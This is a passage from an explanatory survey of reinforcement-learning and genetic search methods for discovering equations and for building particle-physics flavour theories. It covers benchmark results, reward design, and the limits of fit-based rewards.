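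$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

There are far too many formulas to add up. However, $\nabla p$ equals $p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the sum into an average over the formulas that the network generates:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau\mid\theta)\right]$$

A batch of $N$ formulas is enough to estimate this average:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R(\tau^{(i)})-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau^{(i)}\mid\theta)$$

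The last factor is the change in the weights that makes formula $i$ more probable. The number in front of it sets the size and direction of the step. The baseline $b$ is typically a running average of earlier rewards, so formulas with rewards above it become more probable and the others become less probable. Subtracting $b$ makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and $\nabla\log p$ therefore averages to zero.

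This rule is the ordinary policy gradient. It credits every symbol in a good formula, including any that didn't improve the fit, so it needs many batches to identify which ones mattered.

### Learning from the best

A scientist looking for an equation cares about the best formula the search finds, not the average one. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.6, while another earns 0.95 on one formula in five and 0.1 on the rest. The second policy averages only 0.27, so the ordinary policy gradient favours the first, even though it never finds a formula that scores 0.95.

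Petersen and colleagues changed the aim to the average reward among the top fraction $\varepsilon$ of formulas:

$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\mid R(\tau)\ge R_\varepsilon(\theta)\right]$$

The threshold $R_\varepsilon$ is the reward that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the network's formulas exceed. Finding the gradient is a little harder than before, because changing the weights also moves the threshold. Two facts help:

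$$\varepsilon J_{\text{risk}}=\sum_{R\ge R_\varepsilon}p\,R\qquad\qquad \varepsilon=\sum_{R\ge R_\varepsilon}p$$

When the threshold moves, some formulas enter or leave the top group. Those formulas all have a reward of almost exactly $R_\varepsilon$, so their crossing changes the left-hand sum by $R_\varepsilon$ times as much as the right-hand one. Taking the gradient of both equations, and subtracting $R_\varepsilon$ times the right-hand one from the left-hand one, cancels the effect of the crossing. What remains is the risk-seeking policy gradient:

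$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{risk}}=\mathbb{E}\left[(R(\tau)-R_\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau\mid\theta)\mid R(\tau)\ge R_\varepsilon\right]$$

It differs from the ordinary gradient in ignoring every formula below the threshold and in using the threshold as the baseline.

In a hypothetical batch of ten formulas with $\varepsilon=0.2$, eight have rewards of 0.60 or less, so the threshold is 0.60. The ordinary gradient uses a baseline of 0.45 from earlier batches.

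| Formula | Reward | Ordinary: reward − 0.45 | Risk-seeking: reward − 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.45 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0 |
| D, E | 0.50 | +0.05 | ignored |
| F, G | 0.40 | −0.05 | ignored |
| H | 0.30 | −0.15 | ignored |
| I | 0.20 | −0.25 | ignored |
| J (fails to compute) | 0 | −0.45 | ignored |

Under the risk-seeking gradient, only A and B change the network, and A counts three times as much as B. C has no effect because it is on the threshold. Under the ordinary gradient, all ten formulas change the network, and it is pushed away from J most strongly. From J, the network learns to avoid failures but not to write better formulas.

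*A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) applies the method with $\varepsilon=5\%$, but the baseline it subtracts is the average reward of the top group instead of the threshold. In the invented batch that average is 0.80, so B would become less probable even though it is the second-best formula.

Petersen and colleagues used batches of 1,000 formulas and set $\varepsilon$ to 5%, so about 50 formulas per batch changed the network. They added a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which stops the network from settling on one kind of formula too early. On one test problem, the ordinary gradient ended with the higher average reward across the batch, but its best formulas stopped improving early in training, while the risk-seeking version kept finding better ones until the end. When the data are noisy, however, the top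 of a batch also contains formulas that matched the noise by chance.

### Twelve known formulas

The main experiment used the Nguyen benchmarks, a standard set of 12 short formulas. For each one, Petersen and colleagues gave the agent 20 noise-free data points and a list of permitted symbols. They ran the search 100 times with different random seeds and scored 2 million formulas per run. A run succeeded only if its best formula was algebraically identical to the true one.

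They compared the result with the ordinary gradient, the popular commercial program Eureqa, and genetic programming. Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas, randomly swaps and alters pieces of them, and carries the better-fitting ones into the next generation.

| True formula | Risk-seeking | Ordinary gradient | Genetic programming | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^6+x^5+x^4+x^3+x^2+x$ | 100% | 1% | 100% | 70% |
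| $\log(x+1)+\log(x^2+1)$ | 35% | 3% | 0% | 85% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 96% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| $x^4-x^3+\tfrac12y^2-y$ (Nguyen-12) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 83.6% | 46.7% | 60.1% | 73.9% |

The square root is harder than it looks because it wasn't in the list of symbols. The agent had to build it from other symbols, for example as $\exp\left(\frac{x}{x+x}\log x\right)$.

Most of the gain over the ordinary gradient came from concentrating on the best formulas, which doesn't require reinforcement learning. When Petersen and colleagues trained the same network only to imitate the ten best formulas it had found so far, it recovered 75.2%.

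The comparison with genetic programming is less reliable. All the non-commercial methods had their settings tuned on two of the 12 test problems. Genetic programming also ran without most of the rules that restricted the network's formulas, because adding them cut its recovery rate to 32.3%. Later work suggests that building the rules in differently might have helped.

The results also show that rewarding fit can differ from rewarding discovery of the true formula. Ranking the methods by error, even on held-out data, would have put them in a different order from ranking them by how often they recovered the formula. On the problem with two logarithms, genetic programming never found the true formula, yet its average error on separate test points was 0.003, against 0.005 for deep symbolic regression, which found the formula in 35% of runs. On Nguyen-12, which no method solved, Eureqa had the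 lowest error, 0.068 against 0.202, with formulas of around 100 symbols. Petersen and colleagues suggest that genetic programming can keep making small corrections to a formula of the wrong form, while their network writes each formula from scratch.

### Counting successes when the data are noisy

Petersen and colleagues also tested the methods on noisy data, adding random errors with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the typical size of $y$. Deep symbolic regression recovered more formulas than the other methods, both with the original 20 data points and with 200.

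Noisy data required a different definition of success. Without noise, the true formula has zero error, so no other formula can score higher. When the data are noisy, a longer formula can score higher by fitting the noise, so the search might find the true formula and still rank a wrong one first.

Petersen and colleagues dealt with this by counting a run as a success if the true formula appeared anywhere on the final Pareto front of reward and complexity. They calculated complexity by adding up a value for each symbol: 1 for a variable, a constant, or a plus, minus or times sign, 2 for division, 3 for a sine or cosine, and 4 for an exponential or logarithm. These values had no effect on training.

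The rule fairly tests whether the search can reach the true formula, but not whether anyone could pick that formula out, because the researchers checked every formula on the front against an answer they already had.

### Joining forces with genetic programming

The same laboratory soon combined the two methods. *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding* (Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid in which the network writes a batch of formulas that becomes the starting population for genetic programming. After a number of generations (10 to 25 worked best), the program trains the network on both the network's own formulas and the best evolved ones. Genetic programming then starts again from a new batch.

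Mundhenk and colleagues tested the hybrid on 37 problems. Of these, 22 were new, called the Livermore set, and meant to cover a wider range of difficulty.

| Method | Nguyen (12) | Livermore (22) | Rational functions (3) | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 92.3% | 71.1% | 33.3% | 74.9% |
| Genetic programming alone | 88.7% | 58.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| Deep symbolic regression alone | 83.6% | 30.4% | 0% | 45.2% |

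An improved version of genetic programming alone now beat deep symbolic regression, even on the Nguyen problems. It restarted regularly, used several kinds of mutation and followed the same rules as the network. Deep symbolic regression's original lead of more than 20 points evidently depended a good deal on the choice of baseline and test problems.

Freezing the hybrid's network weights, so that the network learned nothing, lowered recovery from 74.9% to 66.0%. The type of learning hardly mattered. Recovery was 74.3% with the ordinary gradient, 74.0% with the risk-seeking gradient, and 74.9% with imitation of the best formulas, all within the margin of error. Genetic programming had probably already done the selecting that makes the risk-seeking gradient useful without it.

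The hybrid still never recovered Nguyen-12, and Mundhenk and colleagues could not explain why. Its best formula, though wrong, had a normalised mean squared error of 0.00014, so it accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in the data.

In 2022, Landajuela, Lee and colleagues added three techniques to the hybrid in *A Unified Framework for Deep Symbolic Regression*: splitting a problem into simpler ones, training the network beforehand on other equations, and fitting weighted sums of standard functions. Their system, uDSR, had the highest recovery rate at the time on SRBench, a shared collection of 252 problems. Only 130 of those problems have a known true formula, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). On the others, the benchmark can measure a formula's fit and length but not whether it is right.

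### Where reinforcement learning stands now

Reinforcement learning is no longer the leading approach. *Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 methods on 24 datasets, with 30 runs each. The methods included uDSR but not the original deep symbolic regression. No method was best on every dataset. On the 12 datasets without a reference equation, methods based on genetic programming were among the most accurate, and most of the top performers adjusted the constants in their equations with a separate optimiser, as deep symbolic regression does.

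Newer reinforcement learning systems have improved on the original without closing the gap. Boussif and colleagues trained a policy to produce many plausible formulas. The reward for each formula is the logarithm of the product of its prior probability and the probability it gives to the data. A policy trained only to maximise this reward would settle on the highest-scoring formula, so the training objective adds a bonus for variety. The bonus is set so that a fully trained policy generates each formula in proportion to its probability given the data.

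Boussif and colleagues tested their new system on 116 physics formulas, mostly from Richard Feynman's lectures. The score was the average $R^2$ across the formulas, with negative values counted as zero. The new system scored 0.924, PhySO 0.893 and deep symbolic regression 0.873. Two genetic programming systems, GP-GOMEA and Operon, scored higher, although Boussif and colleagues point out that the leading methods often produce formulas with hundreds of constants, which nobody can interpret.

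Two of the new system's mistakes show how close a wrong formula can come. Einstein's theory of relativity gives the density of a moving electric charge as

$$\frac{\rho_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $c$ is the speed of light. The system's best formula was $\rho_0/\cos(v/c)$. At a tenth of the speed of light, the two differ by less than 0.002%. At the speed of light itself, the true formula becomes infinite, while the other gives $1.85\rho_0$.

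The second case was the average energy of a vibrating object in quantum theory. The system chose $k_BT$, the temperature times a constant, which had an $R^2$ of 0.99 on the test data but is the classical formula that quantum theory replaced. In both cases, the preference for short formulas favoured the wrong answer. Boussif and colleagues expect that more data would eventually outweigh this preference.

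*Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) notes that a flexible formula with the wrong structure can still have a low error, so rewarding low error can lead a policy to settle on such a formula. This is a reason to judge methods by whether they recover the correct equation, as Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ERBench*. Accuracy within the range of the data can mislead, and testing outside that range doesn't always help. For example, $x^2$ and $x^2+\log x$ are indistinguishable when the data are slightly noisy and $x$ is large, though the logarithm may matter scientifically.

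Recovery rates can also mislead. Once a benchmark's answers are public, researchers can tune their methods to those formulas, and a language model may have seen them in training. The benchmark score then becomes a proxy with the same weakness as a fit reward, a danger that *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* also mentions. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore keep their test formulas secret. They also report that every known method recovers fewer formulas as complexity increases.

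### When nobody knows the formula

In the Nguyen tests, the true formula was in the hypothesis space, the data had no errors, and the researchers knew the answer. A reward of 1 was therefore possible and almost certainly meant success. None of these conditions is guaranteed in open research. The list of symbols may lack one required to write the law, and the formula with the highest reward in the search may be only an approximation.

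Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that a method which reliably recovers known laws is a good candidate for finding unknown ones. Recovering known laws is a reasonable test for choosing between methods, but it gives little reason to believe any particular formula a method returns, especially when the data are few and noisy.

Real measurements are a harder test. Imai Aldeia and colleagues included 12 small scientific datasets, some historical measurements and some simulated with noise. Ten had an accepted equation. Only one of the 25 methods recovered any of these equations, and it recovered only the relation between the brightness of certain pulsating stars and the length of their cycle. Imai Aldeia and colleagues also cite a separate comparison of 12 methods on 28 problems from cosmology and particle astrophysics, in which most methods did poorly.

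One of the datasets contained the six planets known to Kepler. After rescaling the data, the formula nearest to Kepler's third law in accuracy and length was

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a-0.56)+0.78$$

where $a$ is the planet's rescaled distance from the Sun. Its $R^2$ rounds to 1.00. But the function $\tanh$ levels off, so by this formula no planet could take more than about 40 years to orbit the Sun, however far away it was. Uranus, which astronomers discovered 150 years after Kepler's death, takes 84.

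A fit reward is better suited to finding approximations, where a close match is the goal. Petersen and colleagues gave their agent the sums $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$ for $n$ up to 50, which have no simple exact formula. The agent found an approximation similar to one that Leonhard Euler published in 1755. One of its fitted constants was 0.57721, approximately the Euler–Mascheroni constant, which the agent had not been given. The approximation remains close for larger values of $n$, which anyone can check by adding the terms. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses the same risk-seeking training to look for approximate formulas in physics.

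## Building particle-physics theories from measured masses and mixings

A search for an equation usually starts from many measurements of the same few quantities, such as the distances and periods of several planets. Particle physics often has only one value for each quantity; every electron, for example, has the same mass, and no experiment can vary it. An agent that builds theories to explain such constants has very few numbers to fit, but its theories can contain dozens of adjustable charges and coefficients.

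### Why the masses are a puzzle

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, contains six quarks, the lightest two of which make up protons and neutrons. It also contains six leptons: the electron, two heavier versions of it (the muon and the tau) and three neutrinos. Both groups divide into three families of two. The families look like copies of one another except in mass, and there they differ enormously. In GeV, a unit close to the mass of a proton, the quark masses are:

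| Up | Down | Strange | Charm | Bottom | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00216 | 0.00467 | 0.093 | 1.27 | 4.18 | 172.4 |

The top quark is about 80,000 times as heavy as the up quark. Among the leptons, the tau is about 3,500 times as heavy as the electron, and the neutrinos are more than a million times lighter than the electron.

Quarks also mix. The weak nuclear force usually turns an up quark into a down quark, its partner in the same family, but sometimes it produces a strange or a bottom quark instead. The relative strengths of these three changes are 0.974, 0.227 and 0.004. Charm and top quarks have three such numbers each, which makes a table of nine, and the leptons have their own table.

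The Standard Model can fit all these numbers but doesn't explain any of them. *Particle Physics Model Building with Reinforcement Learning* (Harvey and Lukas, 2021) points out that physicists insert the quark values by hand, using coefficients with 36 adjustable numbers, while the measurements constrain only 10 combinations of those numbers.

In 1979, C. D. Froggatt and Holger Bech Nielsen proposed an explanation. They gave each particle a whole-number charge, unrelated to electric charge, and added a new field, the flavon, with a small constant value $v$. The charges in any interaction have to balance. Where a quark's charges don't, factors of the flavon field make up the difference, and each factor weakens the interaction by $v$. The coefficient that links quark $i$ to quark $j$ becomes

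$$Y_{ij}=a_{ij}\,v^{\,n_{ij}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of flavon factors and $a_{ij}$ is an ordinary number not far from 1 in size. Every quark has a left-handed and a right-handed version with separate charges. For the up, charm and top quarks, and a flavon of charge 1,

$$n_{ij}=q(\text{left}_i)+q(\text{Higgs})-q(\text{right}_j)$$

The Higgs field, which gives the quarks their masses, carries a charge too. In the best single-flavon theory that Harvey and Lukas's agent found, the Higgs charge is 1 and $v$ is 0.224:

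| Quark | Left charge | Right charge | $n$ | $v^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 4 | 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 | 1 |
| Charm | 4 | 2 | 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 | 0.011 |
| Up | 6 | −2 | 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 | 0.0000014 |

Charges that differ by only a few units can therefore produce masses that differ by a factor of many thousands. The powers in the last column only approximate the masses, because each mass depends on all nine coefficients that link the three left-handed versions to the three right-handed ones. Together, these coefficients give masses of about 0.003, 1.29 and 173 GeV, close to the measured values.

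### An agent that adjusts charges

A theory of this kind has ten free charges, nine for the quarks and one for the flavon. The Higgs charge follows from requiring $n=0$ for the top quark. If each charge can be any whole number from −9 to 9, there are $19^{10}$ combinations, or roughly $10^{13}$. People have found good theories in such spaces by hand, but Giarnetti and Meloni (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning techniques for the flavor problem in particle physics*, note that nobody can be sure these are the simplest or the least finely tuned.

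Harvey and Lukas's agent has 20 actions, which raise or lower one of the ten charges by 1. The evaluator gives each list of charges $Q$ a value:

$$V(Q)=-\min_{v}\sum_{\mu}\left|\log_{10}\frac{\mu_Q}{\mu_{\text{exp}}}\right|$$

The sum covers the six quark masses and the nine entries of the mixing table, 15 numbers in all. For each one, $\mu_Q$ is the theory's prediction and $\mu_{\text{exp}}$ is the measured value. A prediction off by a factor of 10 in either direction adds 1 to the total, and one off by a factor of 2 adds 0.3. The evaluator picks the $v$ between 0.01 and 0.3 that minimizes the total. The coefficients $a_{ij}$ keep the same random values throughout training, so the agent cannot adjust them to improve the fit.

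If an action raises the value, the agent receives a reward equal to the increase. Any other action incurs a penalty of 10 points. If the new theory succeeds, meaning that its total miss is below 10 and no single miss exceeds 1, the agent also receives a bonus of 100 points and the episode ends. Without a success, the episode ends after 32 steps.

In principle, an agent could exploit the fixed penalty by repeatedly taking a step and undoing it. A step that lowers the value by 15 receives a penalty of 10, and undoing it receives a reward of 15, for a net gain of 5 points. Sixteen such cycles would fill an episode and yield 80 points, less than the bonus for finishing. Larger swings would yield more, but Harvey and Lukas report no behaviour of this kind.

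Training took about an hour on one processor. The agent made little progress in the first 15,000 rounds, but its success rate rose above 90% within about 10,000 more. The trained agent succeeded in 93% of episodes from random starting points, in 16.4 steps on average. In one episode, it went from a theory with a value of about −15 to one with a value of −3.94 in 18 steps.

The 93% figure depends on a generous definition of success. A model can miss by a total of 10 orders of magnitude across 15 numbers and still count, which allows an average error of a factor of 4.6 per number. Harvey and Lukas chose loose limits because a promising list of charges might score badly just from unlucky random coefficients.

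During training, the agent found 4,630 distinct successful theories. Harvey and Lukas then adjusted the coefficients of each one by random search and obtained 89 with a total miss below 1. A larger search, covering about $10^{21}$ possible theories with two flavons and two charges per particle, found 57,807 successful theories, of which 2,019 became close fits.

The best single-flavon theory had a total miss of 0.598, or about 10% per number, which is still a poor match given the experimental error bars. The theory puts the strength of the change from up to strange at 0.247, while the measured value is 0.2265 with an uncertainty of about 0.0005. The prediction is more than 40 error bars away, yet it adds only 0.04 to the miss. The logarithm suits a mechanism meant to explain orders of magnitude, but it gives no extra weight to the most precisely measured numbers.

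The adjustment also had more freedom than the data could restrict, with up to 18 coefficients for nine independent measurements (six masses and three mixing angles). In the theories that Harvey and Lukas list, every coefficient is between 0.5 and 2 in size, so most of the 80,000-fold ratio between the top and up quark masses must still come from the charges. The finer agreement depends heavily on the coefficients, so it is weak evidence for the charges.

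The agent could also find published theories from nearby starting points. Starting a few charges away from a known single-flavon theory, it reached that theory in four steps. It reached a known two-flavon theory in three steps, although it had never encountered that theory in training.

### Adding the leptons

Nishimura, Miyao and Otsuka (2023), in *Exploring the flavor structure of quarks and leptons with reinforcement learning*, extended the search to leptons, which raised the number of possible theories to about $10^{24}$. To make the search manageable, they first trained an agent on the quarks, then searched for lepton charges to go with each good quark theory.

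Nishimura and colleagues kept Harvey and Lukas's reward but used a different learning method and a stricter definition of success, which required every entry of the mixing table to be within a factor of about 1.6 of its measured value. Only about 6% of training episodes succeeded, compared with 90% when the reward counted the masses but not the mixings. After discarding theories with a negative number of flavon factors, which the mechanism doesn't allow, they were left with 21 quark theories.

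For the leptons, the researchers also hoped to learn something new about neutrinos. Two of the three neutrino masses are close together, and experiments had not settled whether the third is heavier (normal ordering) or lighter (inverted ordering). About 0.06% of episodes succeeded when the reward included neutrino masses. More than 60% succeeded when it left them out, and two rounds of training under that reward produced 27,151 distinct theories with normal ordering and 42,771 with inverted ordering.

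Nishimura and colleagues then adjusted the coefficients by trying random values. Fifteen theories with normal ordering came within three error bars of the lepton data, and none with inverted ordering did. They concluded that the trained network favours normal ordering.

This result is better evidence about the search than about neutrinos. Each theory received 20,000 random trials, which is few for so many coefficients, so the search may have missed good fits in theories that are hard to tune. Crispim Romão and King (2026), in *Two Flavon Froggatt-Nielsen Models with Genetic Algorithms*, studied a related class of theories with another search method. Their first runs also found almost only theories with normal ordering. When they made inverted ordering an explicit aim, the program found theories with inverted ordering that met every constraint.

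### Rewarding a theory for having fewer parameters

*Towards AI-assisted Neutrino Flavor Theory Design* (Baretz, Fieg and colleagues, 2025) describes AMBer (Autonomous Model Builder), a system that builds theories of leptons. It uses symmetries that can tie the three families together, including $A_4$, the set of rotations that leave a tetrahedron looking the same, and $Z_4$, under which charges run from 0 to 3 and then start again. Besides changing particles' charges, AMBer's agent can regroup the particles, add or remove flavons and, in some runs, choose among nine symmetries from $Z_2$ to $Z_{10}$.

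At regular intervals (every ten steps in the $A_4$ runs), physics software works out the theory's mass tables, counts its free parameters and adjusts them to make chi-squared as small as possible. The fit can easily get stuck at a poor solution, so the software starts from 100 different points and keeps the best result. The agent normally receives no reward or penalty between these evaluations, so it can pass through bad theories on the way to a better one. Harvey and Lukas's agent would have lost 10 points for each such step.

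Theories with obvious faults, such as a massless electron, receive a penalty without a fit. For the rest, the reward is

$$R=c_1R_\chi(\chi^2)+c_2\log_{10}\frac{n_{\text{target}}}{n_p}+c_3R_Z(N)$$

The first term rises as chi-squared falls, and the second rises as the number of free parameters, $n_p$, falls. The third favours a larger $N$ when the agent can choose the symmetry $Z_N$. The targets become stricter during training. In the runs with $A_4$ and $Z_4$, $n_{\text{target}}$ falls from 16 to 7.

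With the final settings for those runs, lowering chi-squared from 20 to 11 adds 3.8 points before rescaling, and halving the number of parameters adds 2.1. Baretz and colleagues chose the constants by hand, based on what worked best.

A theory passed the filter if its chi-squared was at most 10 and it had no more than seven free parameters. For normal ordering, with $A_4$ and $Z_4$, the agent found 733 such theories among 4 million, while a random scan of the same size found 28. The agent's run took about 70% longer because valid theories need more computation, so it found about 15 times as many per hour. Harvey and Lukas reported no comparison with random search, so this result is better evidence than theirs that an agent can learn where good theories lie.

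When Baretz and colleagues removed the third term from the reward, about 90% of the theories that passed the filter used $Z_3$. With the term in place, the agent explored larger symmetries and most often chose $Z_5$. The measurements were the same in both cases, so a small change to the reward was enough to change which symmetry was most common. Someone who saw only the first set of results might have taken them as a sign that nature prefers $Z_3$.

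### Seven parameters for seven measurements

The filter's limit of seven free parameters is fairly loose, because AMBer fits only seven numbers: two ratios of charged-lepton masses, one ratio describing the neutrino masses, three mixing angles, and a phase that describes how neutrinos differ from antineutrinos. A theory with one free parameter for each measurement can often match all of them whether or not it is true.

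A good fit is therefore hardly a test of a seven-parameter theory. Baretz and colleagues call a theory with more parameters than observables descriptive rather than predictive, and one with equal numbers of each is borderline.

A good fit was still not guaranteed, because the symmetries restrict which values a theory can reach, and few theories in the random scan passed. The agent also found theories with fewer parameters. One, based on the symmetry $T_{19}$, which physicists had not used for this purpose before, has only four parameters and a chi-squared of about 10. With three more measurements than parameters, a correct theory would fit at least this badly only about 2% of the time.

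Another weakness is that two of the theory's four parameters are mass ratios taken as inputs, as in the Standard Model. One is 0.0565, exactly the measured ratio of the muon's mass to the tau's, and the other is 0.000271, the ratio of the electron's mass to the tau's. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the electron is so light, though its other two parameters roughly account for the remaining five numbers.

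The reward penalises the number of parameters but not their size, so a parameter of 0.000271 lowers the reward no more than a parameter of 1 would. In a Froggatt–Nielsen theory, by contrast, such a small number has to come from the charges. Baretz and colleagues suggest that a later version could penalise finely tuned parameters.

### Checking quantities outside the reward

The fit uses only ratios, so it doesn't determine the neutrinos' actual masses. After training, Baretz and colleagues calculated those masses for every theory that had passed the filter and compared them with three experimental limits. The limits come from ordinary radioactive decay, searches for a rarer kind of decay, and cosmology, which puts the sum of the three masses below 0.12 eV. (An eV is a billionth of a GeV.) None of these quantities had affected the reward, so they serve as held-out data.

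The table counts theories after the removal of duplicates.

| Symmetries | Ordering | Random scan: passed the limits | AMBer: passed the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_4$ and $Z_4$ | Normal | 16 of 28 (57%) | 402 of 683 (59%) |
| $A_4$ and $Z_4$ | Inverted | 3 of 20 (15%) | 26 of 463 (6%) |
| $A_4$ and $Z_N$ | Normal | 19 of 21 (90%) | 837 of 1,394 (60%) |
| $A_4$ and $Z_N$ | Inverted | 6 of 21 (29%) | 87 of 1,170 (7%) |
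| $T_{19}$ and $Z_4$ | Normal | 309 of 409 (76%) | 4,535 of 6,439 (70%) |
| $T_{19}$ and $Z_4$ | Inverted | 44 of 244 (18%) | 688 of 8,291 (8%) |

The check is much harder to pass with inverted ordering, so the low pass rates there don't necessarily mean that those theories overfitted. Two of the neutrinos must each weigh at least about 0.05 eV, so the masses add up to at least about 0.1 eV, which leaves little room below the limit.

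The agent found far more surviving theories than the random scan did, 402 against 16 in the first row. But in five of the six rows, a smaller share of the agent's theories survived than of the random theories that had passed the same filter. Some of the random samples are tiny, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, training the agent to score well on the fit gave it no visible advantage on the quantities left out.

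Anzalone describes a system called Albert, which was tested differently. Its builders, Alexander, Bradley, Gouskos and Niu, started it with the particles known before 1990, when nobody had yet observed the top quark or the Higgs boson. Its fit used a single measurement, the mass of the W boson. After 320 candidate theories, the agent had found six with different structures, all containing particles with the properties of the top and bottom quarks. The best one predicted a top mass of 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV and a Higgs mass of 146.9 ± 17.4 GeV. The measured values are about 172 and 125 GeV, both within one and a half error bars of the predictions. The result is encouraging, although the builders knew which particles were missing when they designed the search.

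Wojcik, Eu and Everett trained an agent to add new particles to the Standard Model, partly to explain an apparent discrepancy between the muon's predicted and measured magnetism. Their reward deducted half a point for each new particle. The agent found both known and new theories that accounted for the discrepancy, but Anzalone notes that an updated calculation and the final measurement have since removed it. The theories therefore fitted an effect that was probably never there, and the deduction for new particles could not have prevented this.

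### More theories than the data can separate

Harvey and Lukas's 89 close fits already showed underdetermination, since they assign different charges to the same particles and the quark data alone give little reason to choose one over another. Crispim Romão and King's study shows how far the problem can go. Their theories cover quarks and leptons together and have two flavons, one for the up-type quarks and the neutrinos and another for the down-type quarks and the charged leptons. A theory has 66 free parameters:

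- 18 charges
- 45 coefficients, each between 0.3 and 3 in size
- the sizes of the two flavon fields and the angle between them.

These have to satisfy 17 constraints, of which 16 come from measurements and one rules out negative numbers of flavon factors. The quark and charged-lepton masses have to be within 20% of their measured values, and the mixings within three error bars.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which evolves lists of numbers much as genetic programming evolves formulas. It treated each constraint as a separate objective and compared theories by Pareto dominance, so a large error in one quantity cannot mask a small error in another.

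Crispim Romão and King found 100,625 theories that met every constraint, and only 26 of them were repeats, which suggests that many more remain to be found. If the search were equally likely to find every acceptable list of charges, 26 repeats would imply a total of nearly 200 million lists. Some lists may describe the same theory with its families relabelled, which would lower the number of different theories. But the search finds some lists more easily than others, which makes repeats more common and the estimate too low.

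Two theories that fit the existing data equally well can still predict different future data. For example, they can differ in the effective neutrino mass, which sets the rate of a hypothetical form of radioactivity called neutrinoless double beta decay. In Nishimura and colleagues' 15 lepton theories, this mass is mostly between 0.002 and 0.006 eV, and the researchers presented that range as the agent's prediction. Crispim Romão and King's theories, which belong to a wider class, range from below 0.0001 eV to values near the reach of planned experiments. The two results don't contradict each other, but the narrow range describes only 15 theories that one search happened to find, so it gives physicists little guidance on where to look.

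For the same reason, counting theories is a poor way to decide between them. Crispim Romão and King warn that the density of their results has no statistical meaning, because a genetic algorithm returns whichever solutions are easiest to reach. They suspect the same of reinforcement learning, and AMBer's 90% for $Z_3$ fits that suspicion. A feature shared by most of the listed theories could therefore reflect the data, the reward or the search's route.

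### Good fits without the intended mechanism

Crispim Romão and King's early runs met every constraint but defeated the purpose, because the charges in the resulting models explained almost nothing. Both flavon values were allowed to lie anywhere between 0.01 and 1, and the program mostly chose values close to 1, whose powers hardly shrink. With $v=0.2$, five flavon factors reduce a coefficient to 0.0003 of its size, but with $v=0.9$ they only reduce it to 0.59. With values near 1, all the entries in a mass table are about equally large.

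Such a table can still produce a very light particle if its entries nearly cancel. A table for two particles shows how:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1.01\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix gives masses of about 2 and 0.005, a ratio of 400, although none of its entries is small. The light mass depends on the tiny difference between 1.01 and 1, so changing 1.01 to 1.02 doubles it. With 45 coefficients to adjust, the program could find such cancellations that reproduced all the measured masses and mixings.

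These theories were a case of reward hacking because they fitted the data with charges that were irrelevant, when the aim was to explain the masses through the charges. Crispim Romão and King noticed this because they examined the solutions and knew what a real Froggatt–Nielsen theory should look like. They then restricted one flavon value to between 0.1 and 0.3 and the other to between 0.03 and 0.07, so that the charges had to account for the masses.

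The program also did no more than the constraints required. Many early theories had mass errors close to the permitted 20%, and others needed very large numbers of flavon factors. When Crispim Romão and King tightened the error limit to 10%, the program found theories that met it, some with errors as small as 6%. When they asked for fewer flavon factors, it found theories that never needed more than three in any interaction. The original constraints allowed these better theories but did not favour them.

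A genetic algorithm does not train a policy or compute a return. Scoring theories by their fit caused the cancellations, the errors near the limit and the huge number of equivalent theories. Any strong enough search that uses the same score is likely to produce them too.

### Is a learned policy worth the training?

Genetic search appears to produce a list of theories much faster than reinforcement learning. In early tests with a single flavon, Crispim Romão and King's program found thousands of theories within minutes, fitting quarks and leptons together. Nishimura and colleagues needed about 15 hours of training to get 21 theories for the quarks alone, with looser limits on the masses. This was a side observation, not a controlled comparison, but the gap is too large for details of the set-up to explain.

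The evidence from string theory is less one-sided. Abel, Constantin, Harvey and Lukas compared reinforcement learning and genetic search on the same class of theories. Crispim Romão and King cite that study as showing that genetic search was about ten times as efficient, but Anzalone describes the methods as similarly effective, with partly different strengths. Cole, Krippendorf, Schachner and Shiu ran both methods on a string theory problem and combined the results to reduce the bias of each. The same clusters appeared in both sets of results, which is better evidence of a real pattern than either set alone.

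The main argument for training a policy is that it can be reused. A genetic algorithm produces a set of solutions and normally has to be rerun when the problem changes. Harvey and Lukas's trained agent can start from any list of charges and usually reaches an acceptable theory within 32 steps. The advantage is greater if the policy also works on new problems. Anzalone reports that Larfors and Schneider trained agents to build string theories on one geometric shape for the extra dimensions, and that these agents also beat random search on shapes not used in training. Random search is a weak baseline, however, and a genetic algorithm might have beaten it too.

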